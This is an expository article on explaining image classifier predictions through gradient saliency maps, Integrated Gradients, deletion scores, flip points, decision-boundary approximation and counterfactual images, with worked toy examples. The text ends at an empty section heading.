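# Explaining an image classifier's prediction by tracing its decision boundary and removing class confidence

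## Class confidence, decision boundaries and gradient saliency maps

An image classifier is a program, today usually a neural network, that assigns a photograph one label from a fixed list. Suppose it labels a photograph of a small yellow bird on a thistle "goldfinch". The yellow breast or the black wing could account for that label, but the thistle may also have contributed if many of the goldfinches in the training photographs sat on thistles. The output does not show which parts of the photograph mattered. It consists of the label and a row of numbers, which are the result of millions of multiplications that nobody can follow by eye.

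Many methods explain a prediction with an attribution, a number for each pixel or image region that measures how much it contributed. These numbers can be laid over the photograph as a heatmap. One group of methods treats the image as a point in a space with one dimension for each brightness value. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 such values, so its space has 150,528 dimensions. The classifier divides this space into regions with different labels. These methods move the point and record how the classifier's output changes along the way.

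### Scores, confidence and the boundary

For an image $x$, the last layer of the network computes a number $f_c(x)$ for each class $c$, the class score or logit. Scores can take any value, positive or negative, and the class with the highest score becomes the label. A further step, the softmax function, turns the scores into class confidences:

$$p_c(x) = \frac{e^{f_c(x)}}{\sum_k e^{f_k(x)}}$$

Each confidence lies between 0 and 1, and they add up to 1, so people read them as probabilities. Softmax keeps the classes in the same order, so the scores and the confidences give the same label. Adding the same number to every score leaves the confidences unchanged. With two classes, $i$ and $j$, the formula reduces to $p_i = 1/(1+e^{-(f_i-f_j)})$. Class $i$ then has a confidence of 0.88 if its score is 2 higher than class $j$'s, and 0.993 if it is 5 higher.

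Confidence in "goldfinch" can therefore rise because the goldfinch score rises or because the scores of other birds fall. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) used scores rather than confidence to generate artificial images representing a class, so that each image would contain more of that class and not merely less of everything else.

Somewhere on the way from a photograph of a goldfinch to a photograph of a canary, the label changes. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, define the boundary between classes $i$ and $j$ as the set of inputs where

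$$f_i(x) = f_j(x)$$

The label changes where $f_i(x) = f_j(x)$ only if $i$ and $j are the two highest-scoring classes, so "decision boundary" here means only the points where the top two classes tie. The boundary normal is the direction perpendicular to the boundary at a given point. A function's gradient, the list of its slopes with respect to each pixel value, is perpendicular to the surfaces on which the function is constant. Since $f_i - f_j$ is zero everywhere on the boundary, the boundary normal is the gradient of that difference, $\nabla f_i(x) - \nabla f_j(x)$.

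A level set is the set of all inputs that receive the same confidence for a class. With two classes, the decision boundary is the level set at confidence 0.5, but with a thousand classes it is not a level set, because the top two classes can tie at 0.45 each or at 0.2 each. Confidence in a class can therefore be low without the label changing. The textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* includes a photograph of a dog that a standard network labels "greyhound" with only 35% confidence, which is still higher than its confidence in any other class.

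The boundary can also lie surprisingly close to an image. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) showed that a change too small to see can alter a network's prediction for a test image, and named such altered images adversarial examples. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) illustrates this with two pictures that look identical to the human eye, one of which a network correctly classifies as a panda while it gets the other wrong. This makes the boundary harder to use for explanation, because the smallest change that stops a network from predicting "goldfinch" may be a faint pattern spread over the whole photograph, with the yellow breast still in plain view.

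### Gradient saliency maps

The oldest way to attribute a network's prediction to pixels is to measure how steeply the output rises or falls at the image itself. *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues, 2009) proposed the gradient of the class probability as an explanation for classifiers in general. Simonyan and colleagues applied the idea to deep image networks, using the class score instead of the probability.

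Their argument starts from a linear classifier, whose score is a weighted sum of the pixels, $f_c(x) = w \cdot x + b$. There the size of each weight tells how much the pixel matters. A deep network is far from linear, but close to one particular image $x_0$ a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the slopes of the score at $x_0$. The gradient saliency map takes their absolute values and keeps the largest of the three colour channels at each pixel:

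$$M_{\text{pixel}} = \max_{\text{channel}} \left| \frac{\partial f_c}{\partial x_{\text{pixel, channel}}}(x_0) \right|$$

One pass of backpropagation, which calculates slopes layer by layer from the output back to the input, produces the whole map. Simonyan and colleagues tested whether such maps locate the object by entering the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge. They used a colour-segmentation program to mark out a region from each map, and their error was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner. Their network was trained without bounding boxes, so the maps do carry information about where the object is. However, a localisation contest cannot show whether the network relied on the highlighted pixels to classify the image.

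To the eye, gradient maps look like noise with a faint object in it. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, offered a reason. They moved from one image to a copy that a person could not tell apart from it, and watched the slopes for a single pixel on the way. The slopes swung sharply, although the network classified every image along the line correctly. A slope at one exact point is then partly an accident of where the point happens to lie. SmoothGrad averages the map over $n$ noisy copies of the image:

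$$\hat{M}_c(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} M_c(x + \varepsilon_k), \qquad \varepsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

Noise with a standard deviation of 10 to 20% of the brightness range worked best for them, and using more than 50 copies made little further difference. They judged the results by eye, which can show that a cleaner map is easier to read but not that it is more accurate. They also acknowledged that the speckle in a raw gradient map might faithfully reflect what the network does.

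### Saturation and Integrated Gradients

Averaging does not fix a deeper problem called saturation. The gradient measures only how the score responds to small changes in the current image, so it can be near zero for a pixel that raised the score a lot before the score levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-variable example, $f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1-x)$, where ReLU (the rectified linear unit, a standard building block of networks) replaces negative numbers with zero. The function rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and then stays flat. At $x=2$ its gradient is zero, even though the whole output is due to $x$.

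Softmax adds a flattening of its own. Differentiating the confidence gives

$$\nabla p_c = p_c \sum_{k \neq c} p_k \left( \nabla f_c - \nabla f_k \right)$$

As the confidence $p_c$ approaches 1, every other $p_k$ approaches 0 and so does the sum, so the most confident predictions have the smallest confidence gradients. With two classes, the confidence gradient is the gradient of the score difference multiplied by $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 on the boundary, 0.0099 at a confidence of 0.99 and about 0.001 at 0.999. This factor changes only the gradient's length, so brightening the heatmap restores the picture. Brightening doesn't help where the network itself is flat, as in the ReLU example, because the gradient there is zero.

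Most methods avoid the softmax by differentiating scores, but whether that is the better choice remains open. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) proves the same identity for Grad-CAM, a popular method that builds a coarse map from gradients at a late layer. It uses the identity to argue for confidence, because the subtraction removes regions that are really evidence for a rival class. Each bracket in the formula also has the form of a boundary normal, although it is evaluated at the image and not on the boundary. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) suggests scores for methods that suffer from vanishing gradients and confidence for methods that add up gradients along a path.

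The best known of the path methods is Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues designed against saturation. It needs a baseline $x'$, a reference image with which to compare the explained one. They used a black image. The method walks in a straight line from the baseline to the image and collects the gradient on the way:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha (x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

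In the ReLU example, with baseline 0 and input 2, the gradient is 1 on the lower half of the path from baseline to input and 0 on the upper half. The integral is one half, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives $x$ an attribution of 1, which equals the full rise of the function. The attributions always add up to the output at the image minus the output at the baseline, a property called completeness. In practice, a sum over 20 to 300 points replaces the integral.

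Any pixel that equals its baseline value gets an attribution of zero, whatever its role in the prediction, so with a black baseline the black parts of the goldfinch's wing can never appear on the map. *IG2* (Zhuo and Ge, 2024) lists white images, blurred images and training photographs among the alternatives and finds no consensus on which is best.

The walk does not get rid of saturation entirely. *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (2020) split the path for an ImageNet network into a part where the output still climbs and a part where it has levelled off. The flat part gave visibly noisier maps, and the full result resembled those maps more than the ones from the climbing part. The gradient can be nonzero even where the output is flat, because it can point perpendicular to the path, as Zhuo and Ge explain, and these perpendicular components accumulate as noise.

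Sundararajan and colleagues also derived Integrated Gradients from axioms, and argued that the straight line is the only path that treats interchangeable inputs alike. Other researchers later found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims. In response, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, gave four sets of axioms that each single out Integrated Gradients within a class of methods, though these proofs support the method only for readers who accept the axioms.

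### Deletion and insertion scores

If two methods give two different maps for the goldfinch, something has to decide between them. A box that a person draws around the bird will not do, since it would count against a map that correctly exposed the network's reliance on the thistle. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, proposed to test the map on the network instead:

- For the deletion score, remove pixels from the image in order of attribution, highest first, and plot the class confidence against the fraction removed. The score is the area under the curve. A good map makes the confidence collapse early, so lower is better.
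- For the insertion score, start from an image without its detail and restore pixels in the same order. Here a good map makes the confidence rise early, so higher is better.

"Removing" a pixel means replacing it with something else, and any replacement can introduce false evidence. Petsiuk and colleagues used a constant value for deletion and started insertion from a blurred copy of the image. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI, adds that results also depend on how many pixels are removed at a time and on whether the predicted or the true class is tracked. Deletion and insertion scores are still commonly used. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) reports both, arguing that no annotation can record evidence internal to a model.

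Researchers can check the scores on images where the correct explanation is known. *AGOP as Explanation* (Katakam, 2026) tests several attribution methods on synthetic images of 8 by 8 pixels in which a four-pixel shape determines the class. When the shape appeared at a random place and angle, Integrated Gradients overlapped with it more than the plain gradient did (0.540 against 0.225, where 1 is perfect), but both had a deletion score of 0.455. When the shape was in a fixed place, Grad-CAM had the best deletion score, although its brightest pixel never fell on the shape. These results suggest that a small gain in deletion score is weak evidence that a map is right, though the scores may separate methods better on photographs than on these tiny images, which were classified by a network of 234 parameters.

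In Katakam's results, which give a fair idea of where gradient saliency stands in 2026, no method won on every task. When the shape multiplied the background, Integrated Gradients scored 0.048, below a random map at 0.060, while SmoothGrad reached 0.165. When the class depended on an exclusive-or of pixel values, every method failed. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) describes gradient maps as a fast aid to inspection and debugging, but warns that an appealing map may not depend on what the model has learned. The chapter *Saliency Maps* reports that the plain gradient passed the best-known test for this fault, but that small changes to an image can rearrange a map while the prediction stays the same.

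### A linear example

A classifier with three pixels is small enough to work through by hand. Let the pixels be $a$, $b$ and $c$, with 0 for black and 1 for white, and let the score be

$$f(a,b,c) = 3a + b - 2$$

The classifier puts an image in the class if its score $f$ is positive and outside it if the score is negative, so the decision boundary is where $f = 0$. One can read $f$ as the class's margin over the only other class. The image to explain is $(1,1,1)$, which has a score of 2 and a confidence of 0.88.

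The gradient is $(3,1,0)$ at every image. For any linear classifier $f$ with weights $w$, *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) gives the exact step from an image $x$ to the nearest boundary point as $-f(x)\,w/\lVert w \rVert^2$. The squared length of $(3,1,0)$ is 10, so the step is $-0.2$ times the gradient, or $(-0.6, -0.2, 0)$, and it ends at $(0.4, 0.8, 1)$. The score there is $1.2 + 0.8 - 2 = 0$, which confirms that the point is on the boundary. Deletion means setting one pixel to black.

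| Pixel | Gradient | Change on the way to the nearest boundary point | Score after setting the pixel to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 3 | −0.6 | −1, class flips |
| $b$ | 1 | −0.2 | 1, class stays |
| $c$ | 0 | 0 | 2, class stays |

All three columns rank $a$ above $b$ and $b$ above $c$. SmoothGrad also returns $(3,1,0)$, because it averages a constant gradient. Integrated Gradients with a black baseline gives the same values, which add up to 4, the difference between the score of 2 at the image and the score of −2 at black. The ranking also does well on the deletion score. Removing the pixels in the order $a$, $b$, $c$ lowers the confidence from 0.88 to 0.27 and then to 0.12, and the area under the confidence curve is about 0.30, compared with 0.70 for the reverse order.

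The agreement depends on two properties of this example. First, the pixels are all equally bright, so deletion, which depends on weight times brightness, gives the same order as the weights alone. Second, the slope is the same at the image, at the boundary and at black. Wang, Fredrikson and Datta (2021), in *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal*, point out that a linear classifier has one boundary with one normal, and that the usual gradient methods all recover this normal up to scale and a constant shift. A ReLU network is linear only within separate regions of the input space. If the nearest piece of boundary lies in a different region from the image, the gradient at the image may not be perpendicular to any real boundary.

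### The two-pixel example

Two patches are enough to break the agreement. Consider a classifier with pixels $x_1$ and $x_2$ and the score

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \max(x_1, x_2) - 0.5$$

on the image $(1, 0.9)$. Again a positive score means that the image belongs to the class. One bright pixel suffices, much as one goldfinch suffices in a photograph that shows two. The score is 0.5, and because $x_1$ is the larger value, the gradient is $(1, 0)$. According to the gradient, $x_2$ does not matter. But blacken $x_1$, and $x_2$ on its own still gives a score of 0.4 and keeps the image in the class.

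Integrated Gradients also gives an attribution of $(1, 0)$, because $x_1$ stays larger than $x_2$ along the straight line from black to the image. SmoothGrad does give $x_2$ a share, because noise sometimes makes it larger than $x_1$. With a standard deviation of 0.15, this happens about a third of the time, and the average gradient is roughly $(0.68, 0.32)$. But the share depends on the noise, rising from 0.24 for a standard deviation of 0.1 to 0.36 for 0.2.

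The Shapley value, a different rule from game theory, switches the pixels on one after the other and averages over both orders, which gives $(0.55, 0.45)$. Sundararajan and colleagues found the same disagreement for the minimum of two inputs, where their own method gave all the credit to one input and the Shapley value split it evenly. They considered it "somewhat subjective" to prefer either result. That seems right for dividing credit, but it is less satisfactory for someone who wants to know whether the classifier would still predict the class without $x_1$. That question has a definite answer, which the gradient at the image does not provide.

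To get such answers, a method has to test the classifier on altered versions of the image. It can change the image until it crosses the decision boundary and record which pixels had to change. It can delete parts of the image until the class confidence falls. Or it can move along a level set, altering the image while keeping the confidence constant, to find changes that don't affect the class.

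## Finding the nearest point where the decision changes

We can find out what a prediction depends on by looking for the smallest change that alters the label. In the two-pixel example, darkening $x_1$ alone does not take the image $(1, 0.9)$ out of the class, so both pixels have to come down to 0.5. The nearest boundary point is $(0.5, 0.5)$, and the displacement from the image to that point is $(-0.5, -0.4)$. The gradient put all the weight on $x_1$, but this displacement gives $x_2$ nearly as much weight as $x_1$.

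The nearest point where the decision changes can be found by hand for a two-pixel image, but a classifier with thousands of inputs requires a numerical search, and the result can be hard to interpret.

### Flip points

Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2019), in *Interpreting Neural Networks Using Flip Points*, call any point on the decision boundary a flip point. For an image $x$ that the network assigns to class $i$, they find the closest flip point towards another class $j$ by solving

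$$\min_{\hat{x}} \lVert \hat{x} - x \rVert \quad \text{subject to} \quad p_i(\hat{x}) = p_j(\hat{x}), \quad p_i(\hat{x}) > p_k(\hat{x}) \ \text{ for every other class } k$$

The equation gives the two classes equal scores, and the inequality ensures no other class scores higher. With ten classes, each image has nine such problems, one per rival class. Further constraints can keep the pixel values within their valid range or hold chosen inputs fixed.

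The problem is not convex, so a solver may stop at a point that is closer to the image than its neighbours and miss an even closer one elsewhere. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary recommend an interior-point algorithm, a standard tool for constrained problems, with the image itself as a possible starting point. If that fails, they shift the biases of the network's last layer until the image lies on the boundary, and rescale the network's activation functions to keep the gradients usable. They then change the network back into the original in up to ten steps, starting each search from the previous flip point. In a follow-up, *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks* (Yousefzadeh and O'Leary, 2019), they compared three software packages with their own algorithm. The solvers almost always reached the same point, and the interior-point algorithms found a closer one for fewer than 5%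 of the images. This is reassuring, but the network had only 200 inputs, and they acknowledge that a small input space makes the closest point easier to find.

The explanation is the displacement $\hat{x} - x$, and the inputs that change most count as the most influential. The displacement is easiest to interpret when each input has its own meaning. One of Yousefzadeh and O'Leary's networks predicts from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. For one high earner, the closest flip point had a working week of 59.8 hours instead of 60, a different type of employer and a different race. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary question the influence of race. The size of each change depends on how one scales the inputs, since the distance measure has to put an hour of work and a change of employer type on one scale. They leave the choice of scaling to people who know the data.

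For images, they replaced the pixels with wavelet coefficients, which describe a picture as a sum of light and dark patterns of different sizes. One network told ships from aeroplanes in CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs, with 84.2% accuracy on the test set. When it misclassified a ship as an aeroplane, the closest flip point looked almost exactly like the original. They then combined the displacements of all the misclassified ships with principal component analysis, which finds the direction that a set of displacements has most in common. In many of these images, the pixels that were strongest in this direction covered the ship's prow. They judged this by eye, but it suggests that combining many displacements can reveal a pattern too faint to see in a single one.

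### Distance as a sign of error

The distance to the closest flip point can show that a prediction is shaky and suggest the correct class. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary trained two networks on handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, each on one half of the 60,000 training images. Each network classified about 97.6% of the half it had not trained on correctly, which left roughly 1,450 mistakes between them. One of these was an 8 that the network read as a 3 with 98% confidence. The image was only 0.16 from the boundary with class 8, compared with 0.56 for the next closest class, 5, and 2.16 for class 4. For every misclassified image close to a flip point, the correct class had the closest flip point or tied for it.

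Confidence distinguished mistakes from correct answers less well than distance from the boundary did. It ranged from 31% to 100% for the mistakes and from 37% to 100% for the correct answers, and more than 73% of the mistakes had a confidence of at least 80%. Almost all of the mistakes lay close to the boundary. A third network, which classified breast tumours from measurements of cell images, showed the same pattern. On the test set, its mistakes were on average 0.022 from the boundary, compared with 0.103 for its correct answers, but its confidence in every mistake was at least 97.4%.

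The tumour result is based on only about six mistakes, since the test set held a fifth of 569 cases and the network got 94.7% of them right. The digits are much better evidence. But even for the digits, overlapping confidence ranges do not prove that confidence is useless, because most correct answers could still be near the top of their range. The evidence for distance is a set of plots in which correct and incorrect answers separate clearly. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary give no single figure for how much better distance detects errors than confidence does.

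### Approximating the boundary around one point

A flip point leaves the reader to compare two images that may look identical. Vlassopoulos, van Erven and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Predictions by Approximating the Local Decision Boundary*, describe the boundary near that point instead. For data in a table, their method has four steps:

1. Take the $k$ training examples of the opposite class that are closest to the input $x_0$.
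2. Draw a line from $x_0$ to each of them and find the point where the label changes. To do so, classify the midpoint, keep the half whose two ends have different labels, and repeat. Of the $k$ crossings, keep the one closest to $x_0$ and call it $x_b$.
3. Generate $m$ artificial points around $x_b$, on both sides of the boundary, and let the classifier label them. The size of this cloud is $r$ times the distance from $x_0$ to $x_b$.
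4. Fit a linear model to the labels by logistic regression. Its coefficients form the normal of a flat local boundary, and this normal is the explanation.

The method needs only labels and $k$ one-dimensional searches, however many inputs there are. However, $x_b$ lies on the line to a real example, so it is not quite the nearest boundary point. If black, $(0, 0)$, were the only opposite example in the two-pixel case, the search would end at $(0.5, 0.45)$. A tiny cloud around that point would contain only the flat piece of boundary at $x_1 = 0.5$, whose normal is $(1, 0)$, even though changing $x_1$ alone never takes the image out of the class. Vlassopoulos and colleagues reduce this risk by trying many values of $r$ and keeping the one whose normal gives the shortest path from $x_0$ to the boundary.

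Comparing photographs pixel by pixel is a poor way to measure the distance between them, because a slight movement of the object changes many pixels. Vlassopoulos and colleagues therefore train a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks that compress an image into a short list of numbers and decode that list back into an image. The possible lists form a latent space, with 10 dimensions for flower images and 100 for faces. The researchers search and sample in this space, and decode each point so that the classifier can label it. The user also marks some images for attributes such as "smiling". A simple linear model is trained to predict each attribute from the latent numbers, and the final explanation has one coefficient per attribute.

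One test with a known answer used pictures of artificial irises generated from five parameters: petal length and width, sepal length and width, and colour. Two linear inequalities determined the class, so the true boundary consisted of two flat pieces. A network learned the classes with 98.75% accuracy, so its own boundary must lie close to the true one. For 50 test images, each explanation was compared with the normals of the two pieces using cosine similarity, where 1 means the same direction. Similarity to the closer normal averaged 0.925. A variant of LIME, a popular method that fits a linear model to the confidences around the image itself, reached 0.719, and CEM-MAF, which generates a contrasting example, reached 0.640.

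The advantage nearly disappeared on CelebA, a collection of 202,599 photographs of celebrities. Here the network separated smiling women from everyone else. The average latent distance to the boundary was 2.0 for the method, 2.1 for the LIME variant and 2.7 for CEM-MAF. The first two methods both showed that the network relied on sex and smiling, as it should, but also on open mouths and blur. A heatmap could hardly show that blur matters, since blur is a property of the whole picture. But the attributes can also mislead. Vlassopoulos and colleagues warn that if all the men in the annotated images have short hair, the attribute "male" will partly stand for hair length.

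### Should an explanation ignore the probabilities?

Vlassopoulos and colleagues argue that an explanation of a classifier should depend only on its decision boundary, for three reasons. Developers usually train classifiers to get the label right, so the confidences are often unreliable as probabilities. Someone refused a mortgage wants to know what would reverse the decision, not what would move an estimated risk from 0.62 to 0.61. The confidences around an input can also blend several pieces of the boundary into an average that describes none of them.

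For one patient in the heart disease data, the paper's method found that the recorded number of major vessels strongly raised the predicted risk, while LIME found that it strongly lowered it. Moving in LIME's direction also took longer to reach the boundary, but that comparison favours the paper's method, which is designed to reach the boundary, whereas LIME is designed to describe the confidence around the patient. The opposite results for the number of vessels can both be correct, because the slope at the patient may differ from the slope at the boundary.

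A census example in *Auditing and Debugging Deep Learning Models via Decision Boundaries* (Yousefzadeh and O'Leary, 2020) gives stronger evidence that the decision boundary can reveal large differences that barely appear in the confidence. The network assigned a 25-year-old Black man to the lower income class with a confidence of 0.9989, and changing his race moved this by no more than 0.0007. But with his education held fixed, the closest flip point had an age of 41.9, which fell to 32.4 when his race was set to Asian.

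Softmax causes part of the problem by compressing differences between high confidences. When the difference between the class scores falls from about 6.8 to 6.3, the confidence drops only from 0.9989 to 0.9982. The class scores might therefore have revealed the effect of race without a search for the boundary.

For some decisions, the boundary is the wrong place to look. If a doctor orders a scan whenever the risk of a tumour exceeds 10%, the relevant surface is where the predicted probability is 0.1. Two classifiers can share a boundary even though one gives an image a confidence of 0.51 and the other gives it 0.99. Vlassopoulos and colleagues found the probabilities useful when training the autoencoder. They kept the version that best preserved the class probabilities of the images it reconstructed, which raised the share of flowers that kept their label from 74% to 90%. Their premise fits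 a person who wants a decision reversed, but it is too narrow to apply to all explanations.

### The nearest boundary point as an adversarial example

Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) developed the Boundary Attack in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* to test how easily classifiers fail, and it also shows what lies at the nearest boundary of a photo classifier. It starts from an image that already has a different label and moves it towards the original by small random steps along the boundary, keeping only those steps after which the label is still different. Because it uses only the predicted labels, it needs many queries, about 1.2 million per image for ResNet-50, a standard photo classifier. DeepFool, which uses gradients, needed about 7 predictions and 37 gradient computations.

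In one run, the attack moved from a photograph of a Dalmatian towards one of a tiger cat. After about 10,000 predictions, people could clearly see a cat and no trace of the dog, but the network still labelled the picture "Dalmatian". The difference between this picture and the cat photograph contained no spots or floppy ears that could explain why the network had recognised a cat and not a Dalmatian. Ten runs on a single image ended in two different patterns at similar distances from it, so there was no single answer to which pixels have to change.

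The main objection to explaining a photograph by its nearest boundary point is that the search for the smallest change that alters the label is the same search that produces adversarial examples. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), which proposed explaining automated decisions by small changes that would reverse them, describes an adversarial perturbation as "a counterfactual by a different name" and calls for more research before anyone relies on such explanations for natural images. *Semantics and explanation* (2020) writes both as a single optimisation problem. In their follow-up, Yousefzadeh and O'Leary themselves present the closest flip point as a better adversarial example. For one image, they found it at a distance of 0.178, where a common attack had stopped at 0.494.

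Changes too small to see can alter the label partly because an image has so many pixels. If a score depends a little on each of 150,528 values, tiny changes to each can add up to a different label. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) adds that such changes exploit features that people do not recognise, so they don't show what would really have to be different.

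*The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (2020) argues that counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples differ in how they relate to the true label and in how close they must stay to the original. If a classifier labels a changed photograph of a goldfinch "canary", it has made a mistake if the photograph still shows a goldfinch. But if the photograph now shows a canary, the label is correct and the change is informative. The distinction is sound, but it depends on what the picture really shows, which can't be determined from the classifier or from a distance between pixels.

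The displacement to an adversarial example still shows something true about the classifier, since that faint pattern does change the label, but it has no connection to the breast, the wing or the thistle. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) sets three conditions for a faithful changed image: it must look realistic, all realistic images close to it must share its new label, and the change must run along the boundary normal. Where the boundary is smooth, the nearest boundary point always meets the third condition, because the shortest path to a smooth surface arrives at a right angle. But it fails the second, because it lies between the two labels and its neighbours cannot all share the new one.

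### Searching in a feature space

The usual remedy is to look for the boundary in a space where short distances correspond to meaningful changes. Vlassopoulos and colleagues used the latent space of an autoencoder. The classifier's feature space is another candidate. Most image networks turn the picture into a list of features $z$, and a final linear layer computes the class scores from $z$. The boundary between two classes is therefore flat in that space, and a formula gives the exact point on it nearest to $z$.

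The difficulty is turning features back into an image. Zhuang, Dvornek and colleagues (2019), in *Decision Explanation and Feature Importance for Invertible Networks*, avoided it by using a network that can be run backwards without loss from the input of its final linear part. They moved the features to the boundary and computed the corresponding image. As an 8 moved towards the boundary with 3, the left half of the digit faded, and as a 7 moved towards the boundary with 2, a line appeared at the bottom. These changes are visible and make sense, and the method doesn't need a second network to generate them. But the images are a few handwritten digits, and the approach requires a classifier built to be invertible.

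Chowdhury, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Looking in the Mirror*, extended the idea to ordinary networks with a method called Mirror-CFE. It treats the boundary between the source class $s$ and the target class $t$ as a mirror. If $w$ is the difference between the two classes' weights in the final layer, $w_t - w_s$, and $b$ the difference between their biases, the features move along

$$z_k = z - 2k\,\frac{w \cdot z + b}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\,w$$

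At $k = 0.5$ the features reach the boundary, by the same step that DeepFool takes for a linear classifier. At $k = 1$ they reach the mirror image of the starting point across the boundary, where the two classes have swapped confidences. Chowdhury and colleagues train a second network, a generator, to turn the features at each $k$ into a picture, so the user can watch the image change.

Moving to feature space did not by itself prevent adversarial examples. When Chowdhury and colleagues trained the generator only to keep its pictures close to the original, it learned to add invisible noise that changed the label. They instead trained it to keep distances between pictures roughly proportional to distances between features. To check the results, they blurred the generated pictures, which destroys fine noise, and measured how many still received the target label. In the table, C3LT and ExpGAN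 are earlier generative methods, and PGD is an attack that adds noise to the pixels.

| Share with the target label after blurring | Handwritten digits | Clothing | Blood cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror-CFE, just past the boundary | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Mirror-CFE, at the mirror image | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| C3LT | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| ExpGAN | 0.61 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| PGD | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.99 |

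On photographs of faces with open or closed mouths, 94% of Mirror-CFE's pictures received the target label, compared with all of C3LT's. After blurring, Mirror-CFE scored higher, 0.87 to 0.81. It also changed the pixels less, by an average of 0.08 compared with 0.21. On a standard measure of distance from real images, where lower is better, Mirror-CFE scored 8.8 and C3LT scored 35.3.

The blur test is weaker than these figures suggest, since a plain noise attack scores 0.99 on it for blood cells. In their examples, Chowdhury and colleagues describe their own pictures just past the boundary as adversarial for the blood cell and for two of the three items of clothing. Visible features of the target class appeared only further on, towards the mirror image. So even in feature space, the nearest boundary point may have no visible meaning, and a readable picture may require more than the smallest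 change that alters the label. *LeapFactual* (2025) similarly reports that the images generative methods produce near the learned boundary are often not typical of their class.

### What the generator adds

A generator trained on real photographs learns what birds look like independently of the classifier. If it turns a goldfinch into a convincing canary, some of the changes may reflect what the classifier uses, and others may only make the canary look real. In *Counterfactual Contrastive Analysis*, He and Gori (2026) produce plausible images without using a classifier at all. Their method learns what differs between two sets of medical images, such as those of healthy people and patients, and swaps only those differences. A plausible picture is therefore no evidence that an explanation is faithful to a classifier.

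Some of what the generator adds in Mirror-CFE can be traced. The classifier's final features did not hold enough fine detail to produce sharp faces, so Chowdhury and colleagues passed detail from earlier layers directly to the generator. They also restricted the edits with a mask that marks where the classifier's last layer responds to either class. Without the mask, the changes spread over the whole picture, the measure of distance from real images rose from 9.0 to 40.1, and the share of successful label changes fell from 0.94 to 0.78. So when only the mouth changes in one of their faces, the mask is partly responsible. The classifier's confidence in the generated pictures of digits, clothing and blood cells differed from the intended value by less than 0.03 on average. This supports the method, but many different images share the same confidence, so it cannot confirm each visible detail.

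Passing an image through an autoencoder can change the classifier's label before the search begins. Vlassopoulos and colleagues found that encoding and decoding alone changed the label of about 10% of the flower images and 9% of the face images, and they explained only images that kept their label. In *CLEAR*, Zeng, Guo and Kristoffersen (2026) describe how the generator's pull towards a natural image can oppose the classifier's pull towards the target class. Their method separates the part of the classifier's pull that agrees with the generator's from the part that conflicts with it. It also preserves the original content outside the regions it edits, which limits the changes caused by the autoencoder alone.

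*Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* tests generated images on a retrained copy of the classifier and counts how many also change the copy's label. A high count makes it unlikely that the images depend on a quirk of one set of weights. But it does not separate the classifier's contribution from the generator's, because a generator that produced a perfect canary without using the classifier would also pass.

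## Using the nearest boundary point to compute a saliency map

The nearest boundary point of a photograph usually looks exactly like the photograph, so looking at it reveals little, but it can still be used to compute a saliency map. Wang and colleagues calculate the map's gradients at the nearest boundary point, or along the path to it, instead of only at the image. They base this on what a gradient means in a ReLU network.

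### Linear regions and boundaries that are not there

Because a ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, each unit in the network is either on or off for a given image. All the images that switch on the same units form a region with flat sides. Within such a region $P$, every class score is a linear function of the pixels, $f(x) = w_P \cdot x + b_P$. Crossing a side switches a unit on or off, which changes $w_P$. The decision boundary therefore consists of flat pieces, each with its own normal.

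For a classifier with a single score, whose sign determines the class, the gradient at an image is the weight vector of the linear function that the network applies in the image's region. This vector is perpendicular to the plane where that function equals zero. The plane is part of the real decision boundary only where it passes through the region, because the network uses other weights outside it. The plane may not pass through the region at all.

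This happens in the two-pixel example, whose score a ReLU network can compute because $\max(x_1, x_2) = x_2 + \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$. The diagonal $x_1 = x_2$ separates the network's two regions. In the region containing the image $(1, 0.9)$, the score is $x_1 - 0.5$, which reaches zero on the line $x_1 = 0.5$. Following the gradient from the image meets that line at $(0.5, 0.9)$, but $x_2$ is the larger pixel there, so the score is 0.4. The line is part of the decision boundary only where $x_2$ is at most 0.5.

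Wang and colleagues argue that the gradient at the original image often points in the wrong direction. Their evidence, which is indirect, is that attacks typically succeed more often when they recalculate the gradient after every small step than when they take one large step along the first gradient.

### When the gradient is close to the boundary normal

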